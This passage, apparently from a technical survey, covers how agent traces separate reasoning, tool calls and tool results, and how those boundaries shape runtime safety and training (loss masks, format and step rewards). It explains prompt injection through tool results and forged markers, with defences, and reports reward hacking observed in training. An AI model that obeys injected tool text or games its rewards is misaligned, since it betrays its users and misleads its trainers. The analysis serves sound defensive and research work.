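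Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ assistant(rₜ, aₜ) ⊕ tool(oₜ)

Software that drops it builds this one:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ assistant(aₜ) ⊕ tool(oₜ)

The shorter history contains the model's tool calls and their results, but the model has to reconstruct its reasons for making those calls and its plan for what to do next.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that software running these models should return all the analysis messages since the previous final answer if the assistant's last message was a tool call. Once the model writes a new final answer, the software should drop those messages but can keep the function calls. In the weather run, the model should get back its note about needing both temperatures when the Oslo result arrives, and again when the Lisbon result arrives. If the user then asks about Madrid, the prompt should contain the answer about Lisbon without the reasoning behind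 it. The template on Hugging Face broke this rule by keeping old reasoning in front of every earlier tool call.

More often, the reasoning gets lost. Willison (2025) quotes MiniMax's explanation that the widely used Chat Completions interface has no standard way to send reasoning back. Anthropic's interface has one, but many applications don't use it. According to OpenAI, services have not agreed on a name for the field, and both "reasoning" and "reasoning_content" are common. If an application uses one name and the server reads the other, the reasoning can vanish without an error message.

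MiniMax (2025) measured the effect on its M2 model, which scored higher on all four of these benchmarks when it could read its earlier reasoning:

| Benchmark | Task | Kept | Dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 69.4 | 67.2 | +2.2 |
| Tau² | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 | +23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | +12.6 |
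| GAIA | General questions that need tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | +7.8 |

MiniMax reported these figures for its own model, M2, which it trained on trajectories with reasoning between the actions. A prompt without that reasoning differs from the training data, so part of the loss may come from this mismatch rather than from the missing information. *DeepTool* (2026), on a model that also reasons between tool calls, reports better results on all seven of its benchmarks when the software preserved the reasoning.

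In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 80 tasks from WorkBuddyBench, a set of long office, coding, security and web tasks. The agent scored 62.7 when it kept all its reasoning, and 71.8 when its earlier reasoning was deleted after each step, which also cut token use by 63%. Scores rose 23 points on security tasks and 10 on web tasks, but hardly changed on coding tasks.

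The evidence is too weak to conclude that deletion helps in general. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the score by 5.3 points, a gain that is hard to explain from so small a cut and may be partly due to chance. The researchers' own method deletes the 80% of reasoning passages that are most predictable to a second model. On the full set of 260 tasks, it raised the average from 69.9 to 71.8, but scores rose only in security and fell in the other three areas.

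In a more controlled experiment in the same paper, the researchers held the state of the task fixed and changed only the reasoning that the agent could read. The agent scored 0.872 both with the full history and with only its latest reasoning. It scored 0.760 without the latest reasoning and 0.675 with no reasoning at all. In another test, clearing the agent's reasoning after it had written the relevant code to a file made no difference. The researchers conclude that an agent needs its old reasoning mainly when a plan or conclusion exists nowhere else. In the weather run, "Lisbon is next" is useful until the Lisbon look-up appears in the trace.

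Keeping reasoning across a conversation is different from keeping it between tool calls. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in conversations where the model pursued a goal, such as persuading someone to donate. When the software preserved reasoning from earlier messages, average results fell on three of four measures and rose slightly on the fourth, which measured bargaining. This fits OpenAI's advice to drop old reasoning after an answer, though a different model might behave differently. It is safest to follow the model's documented rule and then compare keeping old reasoning with dropping it on one's own tasks.

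### Results that the model writes itself

In the traces a model learns from, a result nearly always follows a tool call, so a model that doesn't stop after its call is likely to make up a result. Suppose the weather agent's runtime reads the output only when the model stops on its own. By then the output might contain an Oslo call, an invented 6°C, a Lisbon call, an invented 15°C and an answer. If the runtime looks for an answer first, it would accept this one and never contact the weather service. If it looks for calls first, it might run the Oslo look-up and add the real 4°C, leaving the model with two temperatures for Oslo.

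Stop tokens are meant to prevent this. The runtime ends generation as soon as the model produces a token on its stop list. For harmony, the list needs both "return" and "call". In the Hugging Face discussion, a user pointed out that the configuration file for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lacked the "call" token, so the model carried on after its calls and "kind of goes off the rails". The user's own code supplied a list that included the token. The user didn't say whether the extra text contained invented results, and one report can't show how often they occur.

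A plain-text closing tag usually spans several tokens, so the runtime has to search the accumulated text for it and discard anything after it in the same piece of output. Otherwise, the first words of an invented result can remain in the history.

A second safeguard is to let only the runtime write tool results. In Harmony, the runtime writes the opening of the assistant's first message, but the model writes the headers of any further messages it generates, including the author. The runtime can therefore easily detect and reject any generated message that names a tool as its author. For a legitimate call, the runtime should build the result from what the tool returned, place it directly after the call, and only then let the model continue.

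A real result can still mislead the model if the runtime leaves something out. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a long output that the runtime cuts at the point where a test failure appears. Their runtime, Simple Strands Agent, therefore removes text from the middle and keeps the beginning and end, where error summaries tend to be. It also reports each command's status and exit code. With this runtime, models matched or exceeded their published scores in 61 of 66 comparisons. The researchers also adapted the prompts and tools to each family of models, so these scores can't be attributed to the fuller results alone. Wang, Luo and colleagues saw a more direct effect. When they hid an error message that their agent had already received, the agent ran another command and got the same error again.

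### Marker text that comes from outside

An agent's tools return text that strangers wrote, and some of it contains markers, which can be there for innocent reasons. For example, a programming agent repairing a parser will read source code full of tool_response tags, and a research agent may open a page of harmony documentation. If the software treats those characters as real markers, the result seems to end early and the rest of the text looks like a new segment, perhaps one from a more trusted author.

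Whether outside text can pass for a special token depends on when the software converts it into tokens. The template on Hugging Face joins the markers and the content into one string, which the software then converts. The software can't distinguish a marker that the template added from an identical string in a web page. It is safer to convert the outside text first, with recognition of special tokens switched off, and then put the real markers around it as token IDs. The page's characters then become ordinary tokens, even if they spell out a marker.

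OpenAI recommends its own library for turning messages into tokens. The library converts marker text in the content type field into a special token, as OpenAI's reply about "json" shows. Developers therefore still need to know which fields accept markers, and should never put outside text in them.

Plain-text tags require escaping, which means replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes that the parser won't read as a tag. Encoding the result as JSON isn't enough, because JSON normally leaves angle brackets unchanged. Escaping can cause problems for programming agents, which may need a file's exact text and could copy the codes into their edits. FunctionGemma avoids some of these problems by using special tokens for calls and responses, and another to mark where text fields begin and end.

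The same problem can return when software saves the trace as one long tagged text. A later parser may split a web page into several segments, even though the original run handled it correctly. Storing the author, type and content of each segment in separate fields avoids this, and the software can add tags when a model needs them.

Correct encoding protects the boundaries of a segment, but it doesn't control how the model responds to the words inside. The model reads a tool result in the same sequence as the user's request, and both affect the probability of every later token, so an instruction in a weather report can still sway the model. Harmony ranks tools last, but the software can't enforce that ranking the way it enforces a stop token. The ranking also applies only when instructions conflict, and a suggestion in a tool result may not conflict with anything the user or developer wrote.

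Developers therefore need limits that work even when the model makes the wrong choice. The runtime can restrict each agent to the tools its task requires, check a call's arguments before running it, and require human approval for actions that are hard to undo. An agent whose only tool is a weather look-up can't send an email, whatever text the weather service returns.

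## How are tagged traces used to train agents?

Training changes what a model tends to write, whereas runtime safeguards limit what the finished model can do. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning depend on the boundaries between segments, because the training software must identify which tokens the model should learn to write and, in many projects, which segments to reward.

### Which tokens count

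Supervised fine-tuning works by reducing a loss, which is high where the model gave a low probability to a token of the finished trace. If every token counted, the model would learn to write the entire trace, including the user's question and the weather service's replies. A loss mask prevents this. It assigns each token xₜ a value mₜ, which is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is an average over the tokens that count:

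L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ

For the weather trace, the mask looks like this:

| Part of the trace | Mask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0 | The user wrote it |
| First think block and plan, with their tags | 1 | The model has to produce both the text and the tags |
| Oslo tool_call, with its closing tag | 1 | The model has to learn where a call ends |
| tool_response with 4°C, including both tags | 0 | The runtime inserts the whole block |
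| Second think block and Lisbon tool_call | 1 | The model writes them |
| tool_response with 17°C, including both tags | 0 | The runtime inserts the whole block |
| Last think block and answer | 1 | The model writes them |

The mask affects only the loss. The model still has 4°C in its context when it predicts the next think block, so it can learn to write "Oslo was at 4°C" after a result containing that temperature.

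Without a mask, an unpredictable token in an observation can add much more to the loss than a familiar one. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to each token of a familiar sentence, but only 0.02 to the "4" in the weather service's reply. With natural logarithms, each familiar token adds 0.22 to the total loss and the "4" adds 3.91, as much as 17 or 18 familiar tokens. The model can reduce the loss on the "4" only by memorising yesterday's temperature in Oslo or by getting better at guessing temperatures. An agent that is supposed to ask the weather service needs to do neither, and getting better at guessing would make its invented results more convincing.

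Software often builds the mask from the tags, so a mistake about who wrote a segment causes a training error. An observation block should have a mask of 0 in *Chain-of-Agents* but 1 in Beacon, where the model writes it. A script that sets the mask to 0 for every block named "observation" would give a Beacon model no training in describing its results. Similarly, if the empty think blocks that the Hermes converter inserts have a mask of 1, the model learns to write nothing where the original model may have reasoned at length.

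### Separate losses for reasoning and actions

A mask can also divide the model's own text. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, do this for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. They split the teacher's ReAct trajectories into reasoning, action and observation spans with simple parsing rules, then give every token three masks, of which exactly one equals 1:

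mᵣ(t) + mₐ(t) + mₒ(t) = 1

Liu and colleagues apply no loss to observation tokens. They reason that these tokens contain feedback from the environment rather than the agent's behaviour, and that a student might otherwise overfit to their wording. They mention that developers could add a loss on observations if they want the student to learn about its environment, but they leave it out of all their experiments.

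For the other tokens, the loss compares the teacher's whole distribution over possible next tokens, p_T, with the student's, p_S. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree:

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

One loss sums this divergence over the reasoning tokens, and another sums it over the action tokens. The total loss adds the two with equal weights.

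Liu and colleagues say they compute two divergences over separate sets of tokens, one for reasoning and one for actions. They argue that in a single shared distribution, the frequent reasoning tokens dominate the training signal and suppress the rare tokens that decide an action. Without the separate sets, splitting the loss would seem to change nothing, because each token belongs to one span and adding the two losses with equal weights gives the ordinary loss over everything the teacher wrote.

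That answer assumes that the two sets share no tokens, which is hard to arrange in ordinary language. "Oslo", for example, appears in both the weather agent's reasoning and its tool call. Narrowing the comparison can also hide errors. Suppose the next token in a call should be a city. The teacher gives 0.7 to Oslo and 0.3 to Lisbon, while the student gives them 0.35 and 0.15 and spreads the other 0.5 over words that make no sense there. Over the full vocabulary, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Over the two cities alone, the student's probabilities rescale to 0.7 and 0.3 and the divergence is zero, although half of the student's attempts would produce a broken call.

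Liu and colleagues report that their students beat students trained with a plain token-level loss on ALFWorld, a ReAct version of HotpotQA, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Their method also orders the training examples by difficulty, so this comparison involves at least two changes. But the researchers credit the span-level losses based on ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time.

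### Masks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training method converts the reward for each attempt into an advantage A, which is positive for an attempt that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse. In simplified form, training then increases this quantity:

Σₜ mₜ A log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training raises the probability of tokens in good attempts and lowers it for tokens in bad ones. Without a mask, a correct answer about the weather would make the model more likely to write 4°C itself after the Oslo call, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to write that number, even though the service's reply was accurate.

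Search-R1 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of the mask in this setting. It trains a model to search for passages while it reasons, and the mask excludes the retrieved passages from the training objective. In an ablation with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score over seven question-answering benchmarks was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. Both versions had the same tags and read the same kind of passages, so the difference comes from whether the training objective included the retrieved text. Few experiments on tagged traces isolate the effect of one use of the tags this well.

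Masks can also exclude text that the model did write. Ha, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking*, separate the reasoning from segments that control it, and use a mask to focus learning on the control segments. They report that their method as a whole makes models more accurate and more efficient.

### Rewritten reasoning in training traces

Developers often edit or construct the traces they use for supervised training. In *ATLAS*, for example, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. They added five special tokens to its vocabulary, which stand for operations such as drawing a line, marking a region or adding a label. No software carries out these operations, so when the model writes the token for a line, it receives no new image and continues reasoning as if the line were there.

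To teach the model these markers, Guo and colleagues started from an existing dataset that pairs visual problems with code for drawing on the images. A program replaced each drawing command in the code with the matching marker and added a stock sentence to introduce it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote the result in more natural prose, preserving its meaning and the order of the markers. This produced 138,000 examples from more than 40 kinds of task. The researchers added 40,000 perception examples without markers so that the model would keep its basic visual skills.

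In the finished examples, a sentence such as "Now I will add an auxiliary height" comes before the marker for a line, but the program had chosen the marker before the sentence was written. The trained model learns to produce the sentence first, and a reader of its traces would naturally take the sentence as the reason for the marker.

Other projects start from real agent runs and change less. ET-Agent, a method for training models to use tools, edits only the reasoning text and keeps the structure of the trace. This preserves the evidence of what the agent did, but the editor can introduce hindsight. An editor who has read the entire weather trace might rewrite its first think block as "Lisbon is probably about 13 degrees warmer, but I should check." The calls and results would be untouched and the trace would still parse, but a model trained on many such traces would learn to state results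 before it has them. A program can easily confirm that the calls and results are unchanged, but to find hindsight it would have to compare every figure in the reasoning with the observations that came before it.

### Rewards for a valid format

A format reward depends only on whether the output has the required segments. Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, give an unusually complete definition of one. (Their system has no connection with the image model of the same name.) They trained a small model to manage other models. At each step, it either reasons or sends a query to a chosen combination of model and tool, such as a programming model with a Python interpreter. The format reward is 0 if the trace meets all of these conditions and −1 if it fails any of them:

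- Every tag opens and closes correctly.
- Each call follows a fixed pattern of model name, tool name and input, and both names belong to the available pool.
- The trace has at least one complete think block.
- It ends with exactly one answer block.
- The number of calls equals the number of result blocks that the environment returned.

These conditions differ in how much they test. The rule about names catches calls to nonexistent tools, one kind of tool hallucination, but not calls to real tools that are irrelevant. This check is useful because reinforcement learning can make tool hallucination more common. The rule about counts can catch a call that never ran. The rule about the think block sets no standard for its contents, so a block containing only "OK" would pass.

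The effect of a format penalty depends on how it combines with the reward for a correct answer. Take three attempts at the weather question, scored so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and any malformed output earns −1. One attempt answers "Lisbon" in the right format, another answers "Oslo" in the right format, and the last answers "Lisbon" but leaves a tag unclosed. Many projects train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with others at the same question:

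Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The rewards 1, 0 and −1 have a mean of 0. Their squared distances from the mean are 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 2/3, so the standard deviation is √(2/3), or about 0.82. The advantages are therefore about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. (With the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, they would be 1, 0 and −1.)

Training thus makes the correct but malformed attempt less probable and leaves the probability of the wrong answer unchanged. The −1.22 applies to every token the model wrote in the malformed attempt, so it also penalizes two accurate look-ups and a correct subtraction. Developers accept this because a runtime can't use an answer it can't find. The penalty is harder to justify when the format check is faulty. Nacar and colleagues describe strict validators that rejected outputs with a think block before the call. A format reward based on those validators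 would have trained the model to stop reasoning.

Wu and colleagues use a milder scheme that adds the rewards together. The table compares the two schemes but omits the 0.15 penalty that Wu and colleagues apply for choosing a model other than the best one for the task.

| Output | Any malformed output earns −1 | Format and answer rewards added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formed | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, well formed | 0 | 0 |
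| Correct, malformed | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, malformed | −1 | −1 |

When the rewards for format and correctness are added together, a correct answer with a broken tag earns the same reward as a wrong answer with perfect tags, provided the scorer can still find the answer. NVIDIA trained its Tool-N1 model with a different scheme, in which an output earns 1 if both its format and its tool call are correct and 0 otherwise.

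Comparing attempts within a group can also reinforce wrong answers when the question is hard. Suppose four attempts all give the wrong answer, and only one is malformed. Their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, so the advantages are about 0.58 for each well-formed attempt and −1.73 for the malformed one. Training then makes the three well-formed wrong answers more probable because they have the right tags. Early in training this may be what the developers want, since a model has to produce readable answers before anyone can reward correct ones. But if the model keeps failing on a class of questions, it learns only the format from them.

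An all-or-nothing reward also gives the same score to a trace that breaks one rule and a trace that breaks five. A graded version might subtract 0.2 for each condition that fails. The model would then get credit for fixing one fault at a time, which helps when it rarely meets every condition at once. But a trace that meets four conditions and has an unreadable tool call would lose only 0.2, even though the runtime can't use it. A designer can limit this problem by penalizing faults that stop a run more heavily.

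Wu and colleagues tested the value of their format reward by training the model again without it. They trained on three datasets, for arithmetic, factual questions and short programs, and tested on ten benchmarks, seven of which the model had not trained on:

| Training | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None, with the same model prompted to choose | 36.4% |
| All rewards | 59.4% |
| Without the model selection reward | 56.3% |
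| Without the format reward | 53.3% |

Scores fell on all ten benchmarks without the format reward, so the direction of the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is less certain. The largest drops were on two small sets of competition mathematics problems: 12.5 points on AMC (five of 40 problems) and 10 points on AIME 2024 (three of 30). The average gives these sets the same weight as a logic benchmark with 1,572 questions.

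The researchers attribute the drop to malformed tool calls, which fail and then derail the rest of the run. If they are right, the format reward helped by keeping the calls executable. The experiment removed all five conditions together, including the required think block, so it doesn't show how much that block contributed. Even without the format reward, the trained model scored 16.9 points higher than the prompted one.

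### Rewards for using a marker

The image model of Guo and colleagues earned a reward for using the new markers, and this had a side effect. The full reward has five terms:

r = λ₁ (accuracy) + λ₂ (marker use) + λ₃ (format) − λ₄ (excess length) − λ₅ (marker overuse)

Each λ is a weight. The researchers gave the marker reward only if the output had at least one marker and reached the correct answer, to discourage the model from writing markers for their own sake. The format term depends on whether software can parse the final answer. The last two terms are graded penalties. An output can have a certain number of markers without penalty, after which the penalty rises linearly up to a maximum.

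The researchers then removed the format reward and the two penalties one at a time and measured accuracy on BLINK, a benchmark of visual tasks such as counting and jigsaw puzzles:

| Reward | BLINK average |
|---|---|
| Complete | 51.3 |
| Without the format reward | 50.0 |
| Without the length penalty | 49.2 |
| Without the overuse penalty | 47.0 |

Without the overuse penalty, the model wrote up to 18.7 markers per output, while Guo and colleagues describe normal traces as averaging 4.8. They call the overuse reward hacking, meaning that the model increased its reward without doing the task better. They say it wrote the markers only to collect the reward for using them.

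Their own definition of that reward makes this explanation incomplete. If a correct answer with one marker earns the full bonus, the other 17 markers should earn nothing. Either the bonus grew with the number of markers, or something else encouraged them. One candidate is the training method itself, which gives marker tokens extra weight. Markers make up only about 2% of the tokens in a typical trace (4.8 of 203.7), and Guo and colleagues worried that ordinary words would drown out the learning signal for them. They therefore added a second term to GRPO that applies the advantage again at the marker positions alone:

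L = L_GRPO + α · (average loss over the marker tokens)

This extra term adds weight to marker tokens, whereas a loss mask sets the weight of some tokens to zero. When an output with markers does well, the term makes those markers more probable than the ordinary update alone would. Without a penalty for overuse, the model could plausibly produce more and more markers.

The extra weight had mixed results. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the score on WeMath, a benchmark of visual mathematics, from 40.3 to 45.0, and the BLINK average from 50.5 to 51.3. It lowered the score on V*, which tests visual search, from 77.9 to 75.4. Within BLINK, scores rose by 9.8 points on questions about several views of a scene, but fell by 6.4 on jigsaws and 7.7 on spatial relations.

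Guo and colleagues also looked for evidence that the markers contribute to the model's reasoning. They plotted which parts of an image the model attends to as it writes the text around a marker. For example, attention near a line marker fell on the height of a triangle. However, they averaged attention over ten tokens near each marker, and those tokens are likely to include words about the same height, which could produce the pattern on their own. A better test would compare the model with a version that writes the same sentences without the markers.

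The format reward made a difference of 6.1 points in Wu and colleagues' system and 1.3 points in Guo and colleagues' image model. These figures measure different things because a broken tag in the first system can stop a tool from running, whereas the image model calls no tools and its format reward concerns only the final answer.

### Rewards for single steps

The rewards described so far give one number to a whole attempt. If the weather agent looks up Madrid for no reason and still answers "Lisbon", a reward for the answer makes the useless look-up more probable along with everything else the agent did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to correct this in *RLVMR* by rewarding particular kinds of step. Their agent must tag each step with its purpose, such as planning, exploration, reflection or monitoring. Programmed rules then reward actions that help solve the problem, and training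 combines these rewards with one for the final outcome.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 83.6% of tasks in the hardest split, which contains types of tasks absent from training. The researchers also found fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors, and attribute the success rate to better reasoning.

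The recorded actions support a narrower conclusion, about the agent's behaviour. In a text game, a program can check whether an exploration step reached a new room, or whether the action after a reflection differed from the one that had just failed. It can do this without using the text of the reflection, so an agent could pass both checks by writing "Let me reconsider" every time and then trying another door.

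In such a scheme, the tag determines which rule the program applies. The program checks a step tagged as exploration for something new and a step tagged as reflection for a correction. This training could teach the model to choose whichever tag its next action can satisfy, which would make its tags accurate without improving its reasoning. One could test what the tags add by applying the same rules to the same actions in an agent that doesn't tag its steps. Reducing repeated actions is useful either way, since each one takes time and money.

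### Checks on the contents of a step

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, go further and check some of what the agent wrote. Their software goes through a finished trace and extracts items that a fixed rule can test. The rules depend on the subject:

| Subject | What the rules test |
|---|---|
| Questions that need several sources | Whether a claim matches a passage in its source, and whether recorded actions match what the agent certifies about them |
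| Programming | Whether each version of the code descends from the recorded one before it, and whether the developer's tests give the same result again |
| Images | Whether repeating a crop gives the recorded image, and whether the answer agrees with the stated claim as a string of text |
| Mathematics | Whether the numerical equations in the text are true |

Each item gets a score between 0 and 1, and an item fails if the trace lacks the evidence needed to check it. The software adds up the weighted scores and assigns them to the steps where the items appeared. With E for the reward for the final answer and P for the total from the checks, the reward for a trace is:

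R = wE + (1 − w)P

For the first 50 updates, w is 1, so only the answer counts. After that, the software picks a random w between 0 and 1 for each question. The researchers call the verifier "plug-and-play" because the training method receives only the scores and step numbers, so a developer can replace the rules without changing the rest.

The checks are mainly used to learn from groups in which every attempt has the same outcome. If three attempts all answer "Lisbon", a reward for the answer alone gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. But if their totals from the checks are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the advantages for the complete traces are 1, 0 and −1 (Xu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation).

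When all the answers in a group are correct, the weight w has almost no influence. GRPO removes the common term wE when it subtracts the mean, and the factor 1 − w cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation. The size of the differences cancels too. Totals of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 would also give advantages of almost exactly 1, 0 and −1, because only a small constant in the denominator reduces them. A trivial difference in the checks can therefore produce a full-sized update, so the quality of the rules matters more than their nominal weight suggests.

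When the answers differ, the weight does matter. Suppose one attempt is correct but passes few checks (E = 1, P = 0.2), and another is wrong but passes most of them (E = 0, P = 0.9). The wrong attempt scores higher whenever w is below about 0.41. Since w is uniformly random, this would happen for roughly 41% of questions with such a pair. A fixed weight above one half would prevent this, because P can't exceed 1, but it would make the checks count for less in mixed groups.

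On HotpotQA, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 60.18% with the verifier and 57.73% with ordinary GRPO. This comparison alone can't show that the modest gain of 2.45 points came from checking whether items were true, because any additional score that varies between attempts lets GRPO learn from groups where it would otherwise learn nothing. A run with the same scores shuffled among the attempts would separate the two effects.

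Xu and colleagues write that a passing check "establishes only the property tested by its rule". They also write that changing unrelated reasoning text leaves the score the same, which makes the score harder to inflate with fluent prose. But a model can still choose what to write down, and failed checks lower the average while steps with nothing to check don't. If all checks have equal weight, an agent that states one obvious equation scores 1.0, and an agent that states five useful equations but makes a mistake in one scores 0.8.

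A flawed version of the weather trace shows what each kind of rule can check. The model misreads Oslo's 4°C and writes "Oslo was at 14°C. 17 − 14 = 3, so Lisbon was warmer." It then answers "Lisbon".

| Rule | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| All tags present and closed | Pass | The labels |
| Both cities looked up, no repeated calls | Pass | The behaviour |
| Equations true | Pass | The subtraction, whatever its inputs |
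| Answer correct | Pass | The outcome |
| Figures match the tool results | Fail | The agreement between the reasoning and the observations |

Only the last rule compares the model's text with text the runtime inserted, so it depends on the same boundary as the loss mask. If a training run rewarded passing this check, the model would probably learn to copy the temperature correctly, and the corrected trace would pass every rule in the table. The trace could pass even if the model had chosen Lisbon before reading either number, because rewarding the reasoning text can change what the model writes there without changing how it chooses an answer.

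## Does reasoning before a tool call make agents more accurate?

Tidier reasoning doesn't prove better decisions, so to find out whether reasoning helps, researchers have to compare agents that write it with agents that don't. Most such comparisons change several things at once. If the weather agent answers more questions correctly when it writes a think block before each look-up, the improvement could come from the marker, the extra tokens or their content, such as a reminder that Lisbon is next. If the developers trained one agent to write the block and another to skip it, the improvement could also come from the difference in their weights.

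Any of these differences could raise accuracy. A marker may trigger behavior that the model learned from tagged training data. Extra tokens give the network more computation before it makes a call, because the model runs once for each token. The content may include a plan or an intermediate result that the model can use later. Training on reasoning may change the model's choices even when it writes no reasoning. A fair test would change one of the four and hold the others fixed.

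Four recent studies partly address this question. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to call functions and varied whether the reward required a reasoning block. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) removed the scratchpad from an existing model, with no further training. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) added reasoning to an agent that searches a large catalogue of tools. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the format constant and varied how much reasoning came before each call in the training examples.

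| Comparison | Place for reasoning | Amount of reasoning | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: reward with or without the reasoning format | Required or not | Not controlled | Differs |
| Zhang and colleagues: fine-tuning on traces with or without reasoning | Present or absent | Differs | Differs |
| Moghe and Chin: reasoning field in the output | Present or absent | Differs | Same model |
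| Moghe and Chin: think tool | Present or absent | Differs | Same model |
| Dai and colleagues: reasoning before every search | Present or absent | Differs | Differs |
| Dai and colleagues: built-in thinking | On or off | Differs | Same model |
| Hu and colleagues: selection of examples | Unchanged | Differs per call | Different examples, similar total |
| Hu and colleagues: shortened reasoning | Unchanged | Differs per call | Same examples, more repetition |

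The content of the reasoning also varies in every row.

### Requiring a reasoning block in training

Tool-N1 starts from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. It is prompted to reason between think tags and then write its call between tool_call tags. An output earns the all-or-nothing reward only if it has both pairs of tags and its call matches the reference in function name and every argument. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which supplies a request and descriptions of the available functions, then checks the call. The leaderboard's "live" questions come from real-world data, and the others are synthetic.

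The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version again with a reward that no longer demanded the reasoning format. They also tried two rewards that kept the format but gave partial credit:

| Reward | Synthetic | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, reasoning format required | 89.25% | 80.38% | 84.82% |
| All or nothing, reasoning format not required | 87.63% | 76.24% | 81.94% |
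| Partial credit of 0.2 for the format | 87.83% | 79.64% | 83.74% |
| Partial credit of 0.2 each for the format and the function's name | 88.54% | 76.61% | 82.58% |

Requiring the format raised the live score by 4.14 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that structured reasoning is crucial. The last row makes that conclusion less secure, because its reward also encouraged the reasoning block, yet the live score was only 0.37 points higher than with no format requirement. They attribute the low score to reward hacking, since the model can collect partial credit without getting the whole call right. If so, details of the reward that are unrelated to reasoning can change the live score almost as much as the reasoning requirement does. The researchers report no margins of error, which makes a difference of this size harder to interpret.

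The interpretation also depends on whether the second model kept reasoning. If it stopped, the comparison mostly measures the effect of reasoning, but if it continued outside the tags, the marker or the altered reward would have to explain the drop. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have driven the improvement during training, because the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs stayed about the same length while its accuracy rose, and the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs became shorter.

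A second comparison used supervised fine-tuning on 5,518 examples. Models trained on the tool calls alone averaged 81.47%, and models also trained on written reasoning averaged 82.71%. Zhang and colleagues call the extra benefit limited and suspect that a model imitating another model's reasoning learns its surface patterns but not how to make the decision. Reinforcement learning on the same examples reached 83.24%, which fits that view, although a half-point lead is weak support for it.

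All these figures come from single-turn questions. The model doesn't receive a result and decide what to do next, so the benchmark can't measure whether reasoning helps an agent use what a tool returned.

### A tool for thinking

Reasoning can also take the form of a tool call. The best-known example is Anthropic's "think" tool, to which the model passes a thought without changing anything outside the trace. Moghe and Chin describe it as meant for agents that must analyse tool outputs, follow long chains of calls and make a series of decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. The agent can use the tool between other calls, unlike a thinking mode that operates before the response begins. The trace marks each thought as an action, so anyone who counts tool calls to measure how much an agent did should leave out calls to this tool.

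The two researchers tested such a tool on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the agent must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. They ran DeepSeek V3.2, with its built-in thinking switched off, on 400 public puzzles.

Their simplest comparison used a single model call and no tools. The model first returned only the answer grid, as JSON. The researchers then added a "reasoning" field before the answer and told the model to use it. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 30%, and the cost per puzzle rose from 0.2 to 0.4 cents. The same change raised a second model's accuracy (Qwen3-235B) from 17.2% to 28.3% on 99 of the puzzles. This is good evidence that writing something before the answer helps on these puzzles, since the model's weights stayed the same. But the researchers added the field's name,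 the instruction, the extra tokens and their content all at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The think tool was part of a more elaborate agent. Five "explorers" studied the example grids and summarized the patterns they found. Five "definers" read the summaries, and each wrote a Python program for the rule. The runtime tested the programs on the example grids, ranked them, and submitted the two best that predicted different answers. A puzzle counted as solved if either answer was right, a measure called pass@2.

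When Moghe and Chin removed the think tool from the definers, pass@2 fell from 57.5% to 51.75% (from 230 to 207 of the 400 puzzles). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 2.5 to 9 points, but it comes from resampling the puzzles, so it doesn't include variation between runs of the same agent. Moghe and Chin had also chosen the agent's settings on these puzzles with the think tool in place, which may slightly favour the version with the tool.

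The definers could still reason without the scratchpad tool, because the tool for submitting a program kept its fields for reasoning and for a summary of the rule. The experiment therefore changed both how much the definers reasoned and where they did it. Moghe and Chin say they can't tell whether the benefit came from the additional tokens, from having a private scratchpad separate from the output, or from both. One way to find out would be to remove the scratchpad tool but ask for equally long reasoning in the submission tool's reasoning field.

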